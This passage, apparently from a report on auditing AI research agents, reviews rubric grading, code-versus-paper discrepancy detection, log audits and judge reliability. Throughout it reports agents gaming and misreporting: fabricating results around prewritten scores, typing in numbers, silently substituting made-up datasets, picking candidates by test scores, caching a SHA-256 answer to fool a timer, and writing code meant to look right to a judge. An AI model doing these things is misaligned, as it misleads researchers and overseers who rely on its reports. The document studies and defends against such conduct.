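For the failure analysis, Kon and colleagues collected 3,238 observations from the graders' notes and logs and grouped them into 361 types. The most common were:

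| Stage | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Incomplete or misclassified experimental variables | 16.05% |
| Design | Unneeded additions to the procedure | 7.62% |
| Implementation | Missing essential components | 39.71% |
| Execution | Errors in the software environment | 29.38% |
| Execution | Errors in scripts and files | 23.84% |
| Conclusion | Missing content | 26.18% |
| Conclusion | Wrong interpretation | 19.66% |

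These shares add up to more than 160%, so they can't be parts of one total. They are probably shares of the failures at each stage, so 39.71% and 16.05% don't show that missing components were more common overall than faulty variables.

In the penalty experiment, requirement 3 holds the network fixed, so an agent would misclassify a variable if its plan varied the network's size along with the penalty. The missing components included label smoothing and two ways of mixing training images, all of which make a classifier more robust. The category doesn't distinguish omissions the agent disclosed from those it didn't.

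### Forgotten requirements and valid alternatives

A rubric can't catch a fault that its writer didn't think of. The eight requirements for the penalty experiment don't mention the optimiser. An agent that trains both versions with AdamW could meet all eight and score 100%, even though AdamW already shrinks the weights in the baseline.

Grading submissions whose quality is already known can reveal such gaps. Before accepting a task, Wu and colleagues scored successful, partly successful and invalid workflows to confirm that the rubric distinguished between them. For the penalty experiment, a reviewer could take a correct script, switch its optimiser to AdamW and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the rubric needs another requirement.

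Changing a rubric after grading has begun makes scores hard to compare. *RECLAIM* uses one generic rubric for all papers, and a model judge applies it to each paper's central claim. Any change to the rubric requires a new version and a new audit of the affected runs. The judge must give a low score unless it can cite positive evidence, so an agent can't earn credit for a step just because its files don't show that the step was skipped.

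A rubric can also be too narrow. Requirement 2 is that the loss contains the penalty, so a judge applying it literally would fail a script that uses plain gradient descent with the equivalent weight shrinkage. The requirement could instead be that each update matches the one the penalty would produce, which would accept both versions and still reject a script with neither the penalty nor the shrinkage.

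Wu and colleagues had experts list valid alternative methods while defining each task. PaperBench handles ambiguity with clarifications from the papers' authors, some of which only the judge sees. Neither approach can cover every valid method, so someone should look at the code behind a failed essential requirement before rejecting the whole experiment.

### Should the agent see the rubric?

An agent that knows how it will be graded can write code that looks right to the judge without replicating the paper. For example, it might add a function called `weight_penalty` with a helpful comment but never call it from the training script. A careless judge would mark that requirement as met. PaperBench hides its rubrics from the agent for this reason, so the agent has to work out from the paper what to replicate.

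A researcher who wants an agent to carry out a particular experiment needs to tell the agent some of what it will be graded on, since it can't be blamed for running three seeds if nobody told it to run five. Wu and colleagues give the agent the scope, conditions and required evidence but withhold the rubric, the private tolerances and the reference results. They also rerun each submission from scratch and grade only what the rerun produces. In the penalty experiment, the agent would know all eight requirements but not that the reviewer plans to compare the gradient with and without the penalty.

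### What rubrics cost and who can write them

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval, including tens of hours of work. *PAPERBENCHX* took more than 1,000 hours of work by experts with doctoral-level training, or about ten hours per task, although this includes building and testing the software environment. That effort makes sense for a benchmark that many agents will use, but for a single experiment, a short list of essential requirements takes less work and may catch the most damaging omissions.

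Language models can draft rubrics, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 summarised papers well but could not write reliable rubrics from start to finish, even after extensive work on the prompts. People also found the long drafts hard to review.

More recent models have also written the rubrics. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write one for each of 310 tasks in which an agent must replicate a figure. They withheld the original figure from the model so that the rubric would focus on the paper's claim instead of details such as axis ranges. They also collected 117 rankings of agents' work from 20 experts and report that their judge agrees with human assessments.

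That agreement supports the overall scores more than the grades on individual requirements. Each score is the average of five parts, and only one measures whether the experiment implements what the paper describes. A run could get zero on that part and still score 80% if it got full marks on the other four.

Lee and colleagues combined the two approaches by having scientists edit rubrics that Claude Opus 5 had drafted. Editing takes less time than writing a rubric from scratch, but missing requirements are harder to notice than wrong ones. An expert can reduce the risk of overlooking an omission by listing the essential requirements before reading the model's draft, then checking that the draft contains all of them.

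## Comparing the code with the written method

A reviewer can also compare the whole text with the whole code without a rubric. This can reveal steps in the code that aren't described in the text. Language models can do much of this reading. In published tests, single models missed about half of the known discrepancies, and a system of several agents missed about a fifth.

### Searching in both directions

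Starting from the text, the reviewer lists each claim about the method, finds the code that should implement it, and checks whether they match. Each claim has to be small enough to check separately. "We tuned both versions on validation data with five seeds" contains at least three claims, and the code could satisfy two and violate the third.

The reviewer then goes through the code and checks whether the text describes each step that could affect the result. In the penalty experiment, the reviewer is likely to notice AdamW only in this pass, because the eight requirements don't mention the optimiser. At the line that creates the optimiser, the reviewer will find that the text doesn't mention AdamW and have to ask whether the choice matters.

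The written method can be either the specification or the agent's report. Comparing the code with the specification shows whether the agent changed the method, and comparing it with the report shows whether the agent disclosed the change. If the specification requires five seeds and the agent runs two and reports two, only the comparison with the specification finds a mismatch. If the agent runs two but reports five, both comparisons find one.

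### How many discrepancies models find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested how well language models find discrepancies between papers and their code. Their dataset, SciCoQA, has 92 real discrepancies and 543 synthetic ones.

The real discrepancies come from "issues" on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users report problems with a program, and from 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. A small language model picked 232 candidates out of 10,636 issues, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from the reports, and the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each case against the paper and the code, and a person decided when the two models disagreed. This left 42 discrepancies from GitHub and 50 from the reports.

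GPT-5 created the synthetic discrepancies by making small changes to the code of 204 other papers, half of them from outside computer science. On average, a change added two or three lines and removed about three.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych sort the discrepancies into three types:

- **Difference** (51 of the real cases): the code does something other than what the paper describes. One paper penalised only the negative values of a quantity, but its code set those to zero and penalised the positive ones.
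- **Paper omission** (29): the code contains an important step that the paper doesn't mention. In one case, a network multiplied its internal values by one number and added another, and the code squeezed both numbers into the range from 0 to 1.
- **Code omission** (12): the paper describes a step that the code lacks. One paper trained a classifier on original and altered images together, but the code used only the altered ones.

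Each of 22 models received a paper and its code in one prompt and listed the discrepancies it found. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini had the highest recall on the real cases, finding 46.7% of the known discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic cases but only 41.3% of the real ones. It had generated the synthetic cases, which may have helped it find them.

The models were best at finding code omissions, because they could search the code for what the paper described. They were worst at finding paper omissions, because code contains many details that no paper needs to mention. Discrepancies were also harder to find in long programs. GPT-5 found 78% of them when all the relevant code was within the first 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of the prompt, but 51% when some of it came after the first 131,000.

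Precision, the share of reported discrepancies that are real, was better. The list of known discrepancies is incomplete, so a finding that isn't on it may still be right. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 such findings from 20 papers by hand. They judged 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's findings correct, 85.7% of GPT-5's and 67.0% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model. Including the known cases, the 20 papers had 129 discrepancies, an average of more than six each. These papers were in the dataset because someone had already reported a problem with them, so the average paper may have fewer.

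A person can check and discard a false alarm, but nobody sees a missed discrepancy. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 implementations were faithful. If each of the other 400 has one discrepancy and a person discards every false alarm, a recall of 46.7% leaves 213 of the 400 with a clean report. A clean report then raises the probability that an implementation is faithful from 60% to 74%, about as much as a matching final number did in that example.

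### What SciCoQA leaves out

SciCoQA covers only mismatches that change the scientific method. It excludes bugs, routine engineering details and code that the researchers never released. It also excludes differences in settings such as the learning rate if a user can choose the paper's value in a configuration file or on the command line. These exclusions suit someone checking whether the released code can run the published method, but they leave out many of the faults that matter in an agent's experiment.

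| Fault in the penalty experiment | Would it count in SciCoQA? |
|---|---|
| The loss never includes the penalty | Yes, as a code omission |
| The loss adds absolute values instead of squares | Yes, as a difference |
| The baseline runs with one default learning rate, without tuning | No, if the learning rate is an option |
| Each version runs with one seed | No, if the seed is an option |
| There is no code for the baseline | Probably not, because it looks like unreleased code |

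The recall figures are therefore of very little use for judging how well models detect weak baselines, which often result from the choice of settings. They are more useful for skipped steps. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini each found 70% of the 67 code omissions, though only 12 of the 67 were real and the other 55 were synthetic.

If a reviewer has an agent's complete workspace and finds no baseline code in it, the agent probably never ran the baseline. Missing code is weaker evidence when people publish a repository, because they may have run the baseline and not uploaded it.

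Settings are easier to compare than methods, since a short script can check the numbers in a configuration file against the plan. A reviewer with a short list of essential requirements can also ask a model about each one, which should be easier than searching for any possible error. SciCoQA doesn't test this approach, and its real cases come from human research, so it also doesn't test how well models check code written by agents.

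### Dividing the search among several agents

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, argue that a single model searches mostly from text to code and so misses steps that only the code reveals. Their system, also called Dude, gives the two directions to separate agents:

1. One agent extracts claims from the paper. If a claim depends on another source, such as a data split from earlier work, the agent looks it up on the web.
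2. Another agent searches the code for each claim and marks it as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found.
3. Two more agents review these verdicts, normally for up to two rounds. They look for cases where the verdict rests on a detail that the paper never specified.
4. A further agent lists important steps in the code that the claims don't cover.
5. The last search agent drops the steps that don't matter for this paper and looks for the rest in the text.

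The review in step 3 prevents a common false alarm. Suppose a paper says only that training "penalises large weights". An agent might assume this means penalising the squares of the weights and report a mismatch when the code uses absolute values, although the text allows both. The filter in step 5 is necessary because the same code can be essential in one paper and trivial in another. Storing weights as 8-bit numbers is central to a paper on compressing models, but has little to do with a paper on a new way to classify images.

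Liu and colleagues tested Dude on SciCoQA's 92 real discrepancies. The table shows their results with GPT-5.4. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Found, of 92 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent, told to search both ways | 59 | 11 | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents, no review or filter | 69 | 24 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
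| Dude | 74 | 5 | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Splitting the work among agents accounts for most of the extra discoveries but also adds false alarms, most of which the review and filter remove. Dude used only 7% more tokens than the single agent. Across four models, its recall improved most on paper omissions, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. In the example with 1,000 implementations, a recall of 80.4% would raise the probability of fidelity after a clean report to 88%.

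The relevant gain is from 58.7% to 80.4%. The 46.7% from the original SciCoQA test isn't comparable because that test used different models and a different judge. The precision figures leave out correct findings that were missing from SciCoQA's list, so they don't measure the share of all findings that were correct.

Dude's web search could have inflated its recall, since the GitHub issues that first reported many of these discrepancies are public. A second test, on 20 recent conference papers with no list of known discrepancies, is less exposed to this problem. Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single agent. This test can't measure recall because nobody knows how many discrepancies those papers contain.

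### Whose mistake is it?

An agent's code can differ from the original researchers' code even if the agent made no mistake. A reviewer needs the paper and both programs to find the cause of the difference.

| Paper | Original code | Agent's code | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 times the sum of squared weights | Adds it | Leaves it out | The agent departed from the text |
| Penalise large weights | Adds squares | Adds absolute values | The text is ambiguous |
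| Add 0.01 times the sum of squared weights | Adds absolute values | Adds squares | The original code departs from the paper |

A reviewer who compared only the two programs would blame the agent in every row. In the last row, though, the agent did exactly what the paper describes, and it may still fail to reproduce the published number because that number came from a different penalty.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues studied these causes in economics and political science. They chose 48 papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods. Agents received this description, the data and empty versions of the results tables, but not the paper, its results or its code. The best of seven combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, got the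 sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and more than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals.

For tables that came out poorly, another agent compared the two programs and traced each difference to a source. The most common source was papers that described their code incompletely or wrongly. The agents' own errors came second, and they were a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents. Other differences came from missing data or from mistakes in extracting the description.

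In one ambiguous case, the data recorded political parties as numbers and the paper didn't explain the coding. Claude Code assumed 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 did, which matched the original code. An ambiguous passage causes a visible difference only when the agent guesses wrong, so counting differences understates how many passages are ambiguous.

The ranking of causes is uncertain. People who checked a sample of 49 source labels confirmed 33 and were unsure about 10. Using Claude as the judge also changed the share of differences attributed to agents. The largest group combines papers that leave something out with papers that contradict their code, so it doesn't separate the last two rows of the table above.

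The labels can be unreliable. In an earlier version of the study, all seven agents replaced a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, with something simpler. The judge attributed this to Claude Code ignoring the description, but for most of the other agents it attributed the change to the paper leaving out the procedure, even though all the agents had worked from the same description.

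The study is still good evidence that the written description is often the problem, even in papers with reproducible results. In machine learning, Xiang and colleagues also found papers that left out details needed to match the original code. When a description is ambiguous, an agent can report which reading it chose. A researcher can also remove some ambiguity beforehand, for instance by fixing the important values and steps in a machine-readable contract.

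### Code that exists and code that ran

Reading the code, however carefully, shows what the files could do. It doesn't show what happened in the run that produced the results.

A described step can be present in the code and have no effect. One of the real cases in SciCoQA involves federated learning, in which many workers train a shared model. In the paper, each worker added up gradients over several batches, but the code stopped after one batch, and the lines for adding gradients were commented out. In another case, the code computed an average exactly as the paper described, then passed on the maximum instead. A reviewer who searched either program for the described step would find it and might not check whether it had any effect.

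The launch command can also override a setting. The configuration file for the penalty experiment might set the coefficient to 0.01 while the agent starts the run with `--penalty 0`. The code would support the right method, and this would not count as a discrepancy under SciCoQA's rules, but the agent would have trained the baseline twice.

A script can also load stored results instead of computing them. This is often harmless and avoids repeating long computations. But if the agent fixes the penalty and the script keeps loading a file from before the fix, the table will still show the old numbers. Agents have also submitted work that used stored results in place of the required computation.

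Kohler and colleagues had a language model search the scripts from 336 runs for results that the agent had typed in rather than computed. It rated 299 runs clean. The other 37 ranged from runs with too little evidence to severe cases, and their average grade was lower, so typing in results doesn't seem to have raised the scores. The agents couldn't see the published results in these runs, but they often copied them in preliminary versions where they could. The search was for numbers written in the scripts, so it could have missed results loaded from a separate file.

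A reviewer can catch more of these cases by starting from the exact launch command and following each function call and setting, instead of searching for a function with the right name. This works only if the recorded command is the one the agent used, and the reviewer needs evidence from the run itself, such as its logs, to confirm that.

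## Auditing logs and files after a run

An audit after a run compares the agent's report with the records of what it did. The auditor, who can be a person or a model, needs the specification, the report, the trajectory and all the artifacts. The auditor should work on a read-only copy so that the audit can't alter the evidence.

### An audit of the penalty experiment

Suppose the agent reports that the penalty raised average test accuracy over five seeds from 91.2% to 92.0%. The auditor first lists the claims in that sentence: two averages, five seeds for each version, scores from the test set, and the penalty as the cause of the gain. The methods section adds more claims, such as five learning rates per version. An auditor who opens the files before making this list can easily overlook claims that have no files.

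The second step is to trace each number to its source. The auditor should be able to follow the 92.0% to a line in a results file, then to five training logs, and from each log to the command and code version that produced it. The auditor also recomputes the average from the logs.

Checking the results file isn't enough. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* describes an agent-written paper on adapting image classifiers. The paper's code contained prewritten benchmark scores and generated each run's result by drawing random values around them, so a results file could agree with the paper even though no model had produced the numbers. A log from real training shows the loss changing over many steps, and the run takes a plausible amount of time.

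It is easiest to find the code that produced a result if the agent saves a snapshot (a commit) before each run and the log records its identifier. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instructed their agents to commit after every iteration and keep a journal of their experiments. Without commits, the auditor can compare the run times in the logs with the times of the edits in the trajectory. If a run ended at 14:00 and the agent changed the loss function at 15:00, the current script is not the one that produced the result.

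The third step is to count. An auditor might find these discrepancies in the penalty experiment:

| What to count | Expected | Found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates tried, penalised version and baseline | 5 and 5 | 5 and 1 | The agent never tuned the baseline |
| Seeds in the final runs, penalised version and baseline | 5 and 5 | 20 and 5 | The agent may have picked the best seeds |
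| Training steps per pass through 50,000 images | 391 | 40 | The agent used a tenth of the data |
| Test scores computed during tuning | 0 | 10 | The agent chose the learning rates on test data |
| Runs with the penalty set to zero | 1 | 0 | The agent skipped the ablation |

In the same study, one of Claude Code's papers claimed to evaluate compiler settings on 87 benchmark programs, but a count showed that the files supported only 20.

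The fourth step compares the planned settings with the ones each run used. To find the settings used, the auditor needs those the program recorded when it started, not just the configuration file. The comparison has to begin with the plan, because a check that begins with the launch script will miss any experiment the script left out, as happened to the agent that reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

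A standard folder layout makes auditing quicker. The agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* had to give each planned experiment its own folder with a script, settings, results and logs. If they couldn't run a step, they had to leave a file in its folder explaining why. An auditor can compare the folders with the plan in minutes and look more closely at any experiment whose folder is empty or missing.

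Last, the auditor looks for discarded runs by searching the trajectory for every launch command, because the agent may have deleted or overwritten some of the output. Most discarded runs are harmless, such as crashes and short trials. The problem is runs the agent dropped after seeing their scores. Suppose it ran the penalised version with 20 seeds and averaged the best five. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, that average will be about 0.6 points too high, which is three quarters of the reported 0.8-point gain. The five logs would still be genuine, and the average would be calculated correctly.

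### Four pitfalls in two research agents

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much logs and code help an auditor. They began by looking for four pitfalls in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** the agent picks datasets that make its method look good.
- **Data leakage:** information from the test set gets into training or tuning.
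- **Metric misuse:** the agent reports whichever measure is most flattering.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** the agent tries several methods on the test set and reports the winner.

The agents had to write a program that sorts sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The task was invented so that the agents couldn't rely on remembered results.

To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the agents. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a program that learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%, so a much higher score is suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or with data it made up, but hadn't looked at the test data. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement.

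The score ceiling therefore exposed a silent substitution that a reader of the paper could have missed, but it doesn't expose every substitution. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run where it scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%, and only the code and logs revealed the fabrication.

Luo and colleagues tested more directly for post-hoc selection bias. Both agents have a step that compares candidate experiments and chooses one to develop or report. The researchers collected sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. An agent that ignored test scores would make the same choices before and after the reversal.

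Both agents chose differently after the candidates' test scores were reversed. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores. Afterwards, it chose that candidate in 49% of trials. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. This is strong evidence that test scores influenced the choice, because nothing else about the candidates had changed.

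The evidence was mixed on the other two pitfalls, choosing easy datasets and choosing flattering metrics. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best published score for each dataset, it made 47% of its choices from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty. Neither agent seemed to choose metrics because they were flattering, but The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the two suggested metrics in 16 of 40 runs.

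### Detection with and without logs and code

For each pitfall, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. A judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash received either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code, and classified the project as having the problem or not.

| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper, logs and code | Problems found, paper alone | Problems found, paper, logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, paper, logs and code |
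|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Accuracy here is the share of all 200 verdicts that were right, so guessing would score 50%. For data leakage, where accuracy was 80.0%, the judge found 83% of the leaks and raised a false alarm on 22% of the projects without one.

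The leakage comparison partly reflects how the test was built. Neither agent leaked data naturally, so the researchers edited the code of existing projects to put test data into the training set, then changed the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no trace of the leak and the judge could only guess, which fits its 45.5%. The result shows that a judge can find a leak in logs and code that record it, but it is weaker evidence about accidental leaks, which may be harder to recognise.

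The post-hoc selection result has a different weakness. The published prompt for that pitfall has a correct description of selection bias but ends with the question of whether the paper "involves data leakage". If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the judge answered the wrong question, which could help explain why it found the smallest share of problems for this pitfall.

The judge always received the logs and code together, so the test can't separate their contributions. The overall improvement is still convincing, because even the smallest gain, for benchmark selection, would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

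False alarms matter more in practice than the balanced test suggests, because most projects probably don't have any given fault. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects leak test data. At the rates above, the judge would flag 83 of them along with 198 of the 900 sound projects, so only 30% of its flags would be right. Of the 719 projects it passed, 17 would leak test data. A judge like this is useful for choosing which projects a person should examine, but not for rejecting projects automatically.

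### Reviewing 117 papers with the workspace open

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* applies the same idea to complete papers. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, 117 in total. An automatic reviewer from Stanford scored the manuscripts from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code, logs and results. They had to compare every number in the tables with the results file and check that the logs showed real training and that the code implemented the described method.

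| Agent that wrote the papers | Manuscript only | With workspace | Claude Code as reviewer | Codex as reviewer | Kimi Code as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The last three columns break down the "With workspace" scores by reviewer. All three agents' average scores fell when reviewers could open the workspace, and the study treats this as a sign that reviews of the manuscript alone are too generous. The drop is weak evidence for that, because the reviewer and the scoring rules also changed. Kimi Code saw the same files as the other two reviewers but gave all three agents higher scores than the Stanford reviewer had, so if it had been the only reviewer, opening the workspace would have appeared to raise scores. A fair test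 would have the same reviewer score the same papers with and without the files.

The human inspection is better evidence. Two of the researchers examined each paper together with its files. The reported results or settings contradicted the files in 44 of the 117 papers, including 77% of Kimi Code's, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. A reviewer with only the manuscript would have had little chance of noticing most of these contradictions.

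Codex's low rate doesn't mean it carried out its plans better. In about 21% of its papers, the execution didn't match the plan, compared with 18% for Claude Code and 33% for Kimi Code. Codex also planned the fewest experiments, 5.7 per paper against 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a small pilot study. An audit that only checks whether the report matches the files would pass a paper that honestly reports doing only half of the planned work.

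### How reliable is the AutoResearchEval judge?

AutoResearchEval's failure rates come from a more elaborate automated audit. The judge built by Fei and colleagues reads the files from each run and can also run code. It must cover every stage of the research and cite evidence that others can look up, such as a log line, file name, function or exact value. It is also given nine fixed rules, drawn from earlier rounds of annotation, to help it avoid common misjudgements.

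To validate the judge, Fei and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 trajectories. For each trajectory, the judge and the experts decided which of the 45 failure patterns were present. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Correcting for chance matters because most patterns are absent from most runs, which makes chance agreement high. Two people who each flagged a random quarter of the patterns would agree 62.5% of the time, but their kappa would be about zero.

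The judge reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a single call to Claude Opus 5 with only the transcript. The judge found 80.7% of the patterns that the experts had marked, and the single call found 63.5%.

Fei and colleagues conclude that finding these failures requires access to the artifacts. That is plausible, but the judge also had a detailed rubric and could work in many steps, while the single call had neither. Testing a judge with the same rubric and number of steps but no artifacts would show how much the artifacts contribute.

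#### Validation on familiar runs

Three experts had already labelled the 50 validation trajectories in five rounds, and the researchers revised the pattern definitions between rounds until the experts agreed. This is a reasonable way to write clear definitions, but it also fits them to those 50 runs. The judge's nine rules may draw on the same runs too. The judge's agreement with experts could therefore be lower than 0.75 on new runs. Fifty new trajectories, labelled after the definitions and rules were final, would give a fairer estimate.

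#### Agreement on single patterns

Fei and colleagues give only overall agreement, so the judge's error could be large for some patterns. A judge that was right 93% of the time on 44 patterns and guessed on the last one would still match the published accuracy of 92%.

Fei and colleagues say that experts found some patterns easier to judge than others. The judge's 72.1% rate for code that departs from the stated method is probably among the more reliable figures, because a code file that contradicts the report is concrete evidence. Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of patterns that includes missing baselines and uncorrected flaws.

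#### Ten patterns or sixteen?

The published figures also imply that the judge flagged far fewer patterns per run in the validation than in the full collection. Let $h$ be the share of the 2,250 validation decisions (50 trajectories times 45 patterns) in which the experts marked a pattern as present. The judge found 80.7% of these, and 85.4% of its own flags were right. It was wrong on 7.9% of all decisions, so

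$$\underbrace{(1 - 0.807)\,h}_{\text{missed}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.807\,h\left(\frac{1}{0.854} - 1\right)}_{\text{wrongly flagged}} \;=\; 0.079$$

This gives $h \approx 0.239$, or about 10.7 patterns per trajectory for the experts and 10.2 for the judge. In the full collection, the judge recorded 12,712 patterns in 800 runs, an average of 15.9 per run.

The calculation assumes that the published percentages pool all the decisions. They may have been averaged some other way, because pooled figures would give a kappa of 0.78 instead of 0.75. That difference seems too small to explain a gap of almost six patterns per run.

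The mix of agents in the sample can't explain the gap either, because even the agent with the fewest failures, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 14.0 patterns per run. The 50 runs may have been unusually good, although the researchers chose them to represent the whole collection. The judge may instead have worked differently in the validation, for instance without the requirement to list at least 28 problems, or the researchers may have counted borderline cases differently.

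If experts would also find about 10.7 patterns in a typical run, at least a third of the judge's flags in the full collection are wrong and many of the published failure rates are too high. If the 50 runs were better than average, the rates could be about right. Experts could help settle which is true by labeling a new random sample from the 800 runs.

### Process scores without a judge

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of an unreliable judge by calculating scores from test results that the run has already recorded. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, such as making a program faster or improving a trained model. An automatic test, called a verifier, scored the agent's work at successive commits. Fixed formulas then turned these records into three scores between 0 and 1:

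- **Solution framing** rises if the agent reaches a high score early in the run.
- **Execution** measures how often a commit contains a program that runs and gives correct output, with a deduction for errors while building it.
- **Feedback control** measures how much of its best score the agent keeps until the end, and how well and how quickly it recovers after a change makes things worse.

The scores show differences that the final result hides. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores (0.663 and 0.652) and the same score for solution framing, but GPT-5.5 did better on execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini did better on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). Anyone with the records can reproduce these scores, which isn't true of a language model's verdict.

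Scores for feedback control need careful reading. Gemini scored higher than GPT-5.5 mainly because it had few setbacks and kept its best result. It averaged only 2.5 tested commits per run, compared with 10.1 for GPT-5.5, so it had fewer chances to make its program worse. When a change did make the program worse, Gemini recovered less well than GPT-5.5.

This approach requires a task with a working but poor starting program, an expert's reference solution, and a verifier that can score every version in between. The penalty experiment doesn't fit, because its purpose is to find out whether the penalty helps. If the penalty doesn't help, an agent that reports no gain has done its job, but scoring by accuracy would count the run as a failure. An auditor could instead run component tests, such as the gradient test for the penalty, on each commit to find the edit that broke the method.

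The process scores are also only as reliable as the verifier. In a task about speeding up SHA-256, a standard way of computing a file's fingerprint, Gemini's program computed the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned the stored answer when the timer started. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster. Its process scores would show excellent progress, and a reviewer would find the trick only by reading the code.

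### Missing logs and shared blind spots

Luo and colleagues warn that their auditing method may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs. A missing log doesn't prove that a run never took place, since a full disk or a script that overwrites its own output can also leave gaps. But without the log, the reported number lacks support, and the auditor should mark the claim as unverified.

Logs that the agent's script writes are weaker evidence than records kept outside the script, because a script can print a falling loss without training anything. The harness's record of the agent's commands and the cloud provider's record of when each GPU was busy are harder for the agent to fake if it has no access to those files. A log that describes six hours of training is hard to believe if the provider's record shows that the GPU was busy for ten minutes.

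A judge that uses the same model as the agent can share the agent's blind spots or favour its work, as GPT-6 Astra may have done when it graded its own papers. The scores in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* are mixed evidence of self-preference, since Claude Code and Codex each gave their own papers the highest average, while Kimi Code gave its own the lowest. Codex may favour its own style, or it may penalise contradictions heavily, which would help its papers because they contained the fewest. Using a different model as the auditor reduces these risks, but two models can still make the same mistake, so a person should check the essential requirements.

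An auditor who doesn't have time to check every number can trace the main results and a random sample of the rest. If 10 of 100 reported numbers are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one is wrong, the chance is 20%, so sampling is much more likely to expose a report with many errors than to find a single wrong number.

### Rerunning the experiment

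A rerun is a stronger test than an audit of the files because it produces new evidence. The code runs on a clean machine without any stored results or checkpoints, as in PaperBench.

Repeating a run exactly won't reveal that a script draws random numbers around prewritten scores, because the same seed gives the same results. To check for this, the auditor can shuffle the training labels so that there is nothing to learn, then rerun the script. On a task with ten equally common categories, accuracy should fall to about 10%. If the script still reports 92%, its result doesn't depend on the training data.

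Rerunning the experiment with new seeds can reveal whether the agent selected favourable ones. If it picked the best five of 20 seeds for the penalised version, the average over five fresh seeds should be about 0.6 points lower. A rerun won't reveal a mistake in the method itself, since a script that omits the penalty will still reproduce its results. The code also has to be compared with the specification.

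A full rerun can take as much compute as the original experiment. That may be practical for the 19 runs of the penalty experiment, but it usually isn't for weeks of training. An auditor can instead rerun one seed of each version, or just the first few hundred steps, and compare the loss with the original log. Even a short rerun can show that the recorded code and settings produce the recorded losses, which the files alone can't prove.

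## Checks that stop a run before it continues

An audit after the run can find a missing penalty, but by then the agent has already used the computing time. In the penalty experiment, it would have to repeat nine of its 19 training runs. A check before the first run would have taken a minute. The harness has to block the next step until the check passes. Software engineers call such a check a gate.

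### Why self-review is not enough

Research agents often find real problems when they review their own work, but nothing forces them to act on them. In most of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected, though the prompt had asked only for a review. The load-forecasting agent called its main result uninterpretable but kept it in the abstract. A check could have blocked the write-up until the LSTM beat a persistence forecast or the agent withdrew the claim.

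Self-review also fails when the agent builds its original mistake into the check. Lee and colleagues report that an agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of kernels (a type of mathematical function) at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. Its completion checker took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it counted 41 of 41 runs as complete although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept trusting the checker in later reviews, so more rounds of self-review didn't help.

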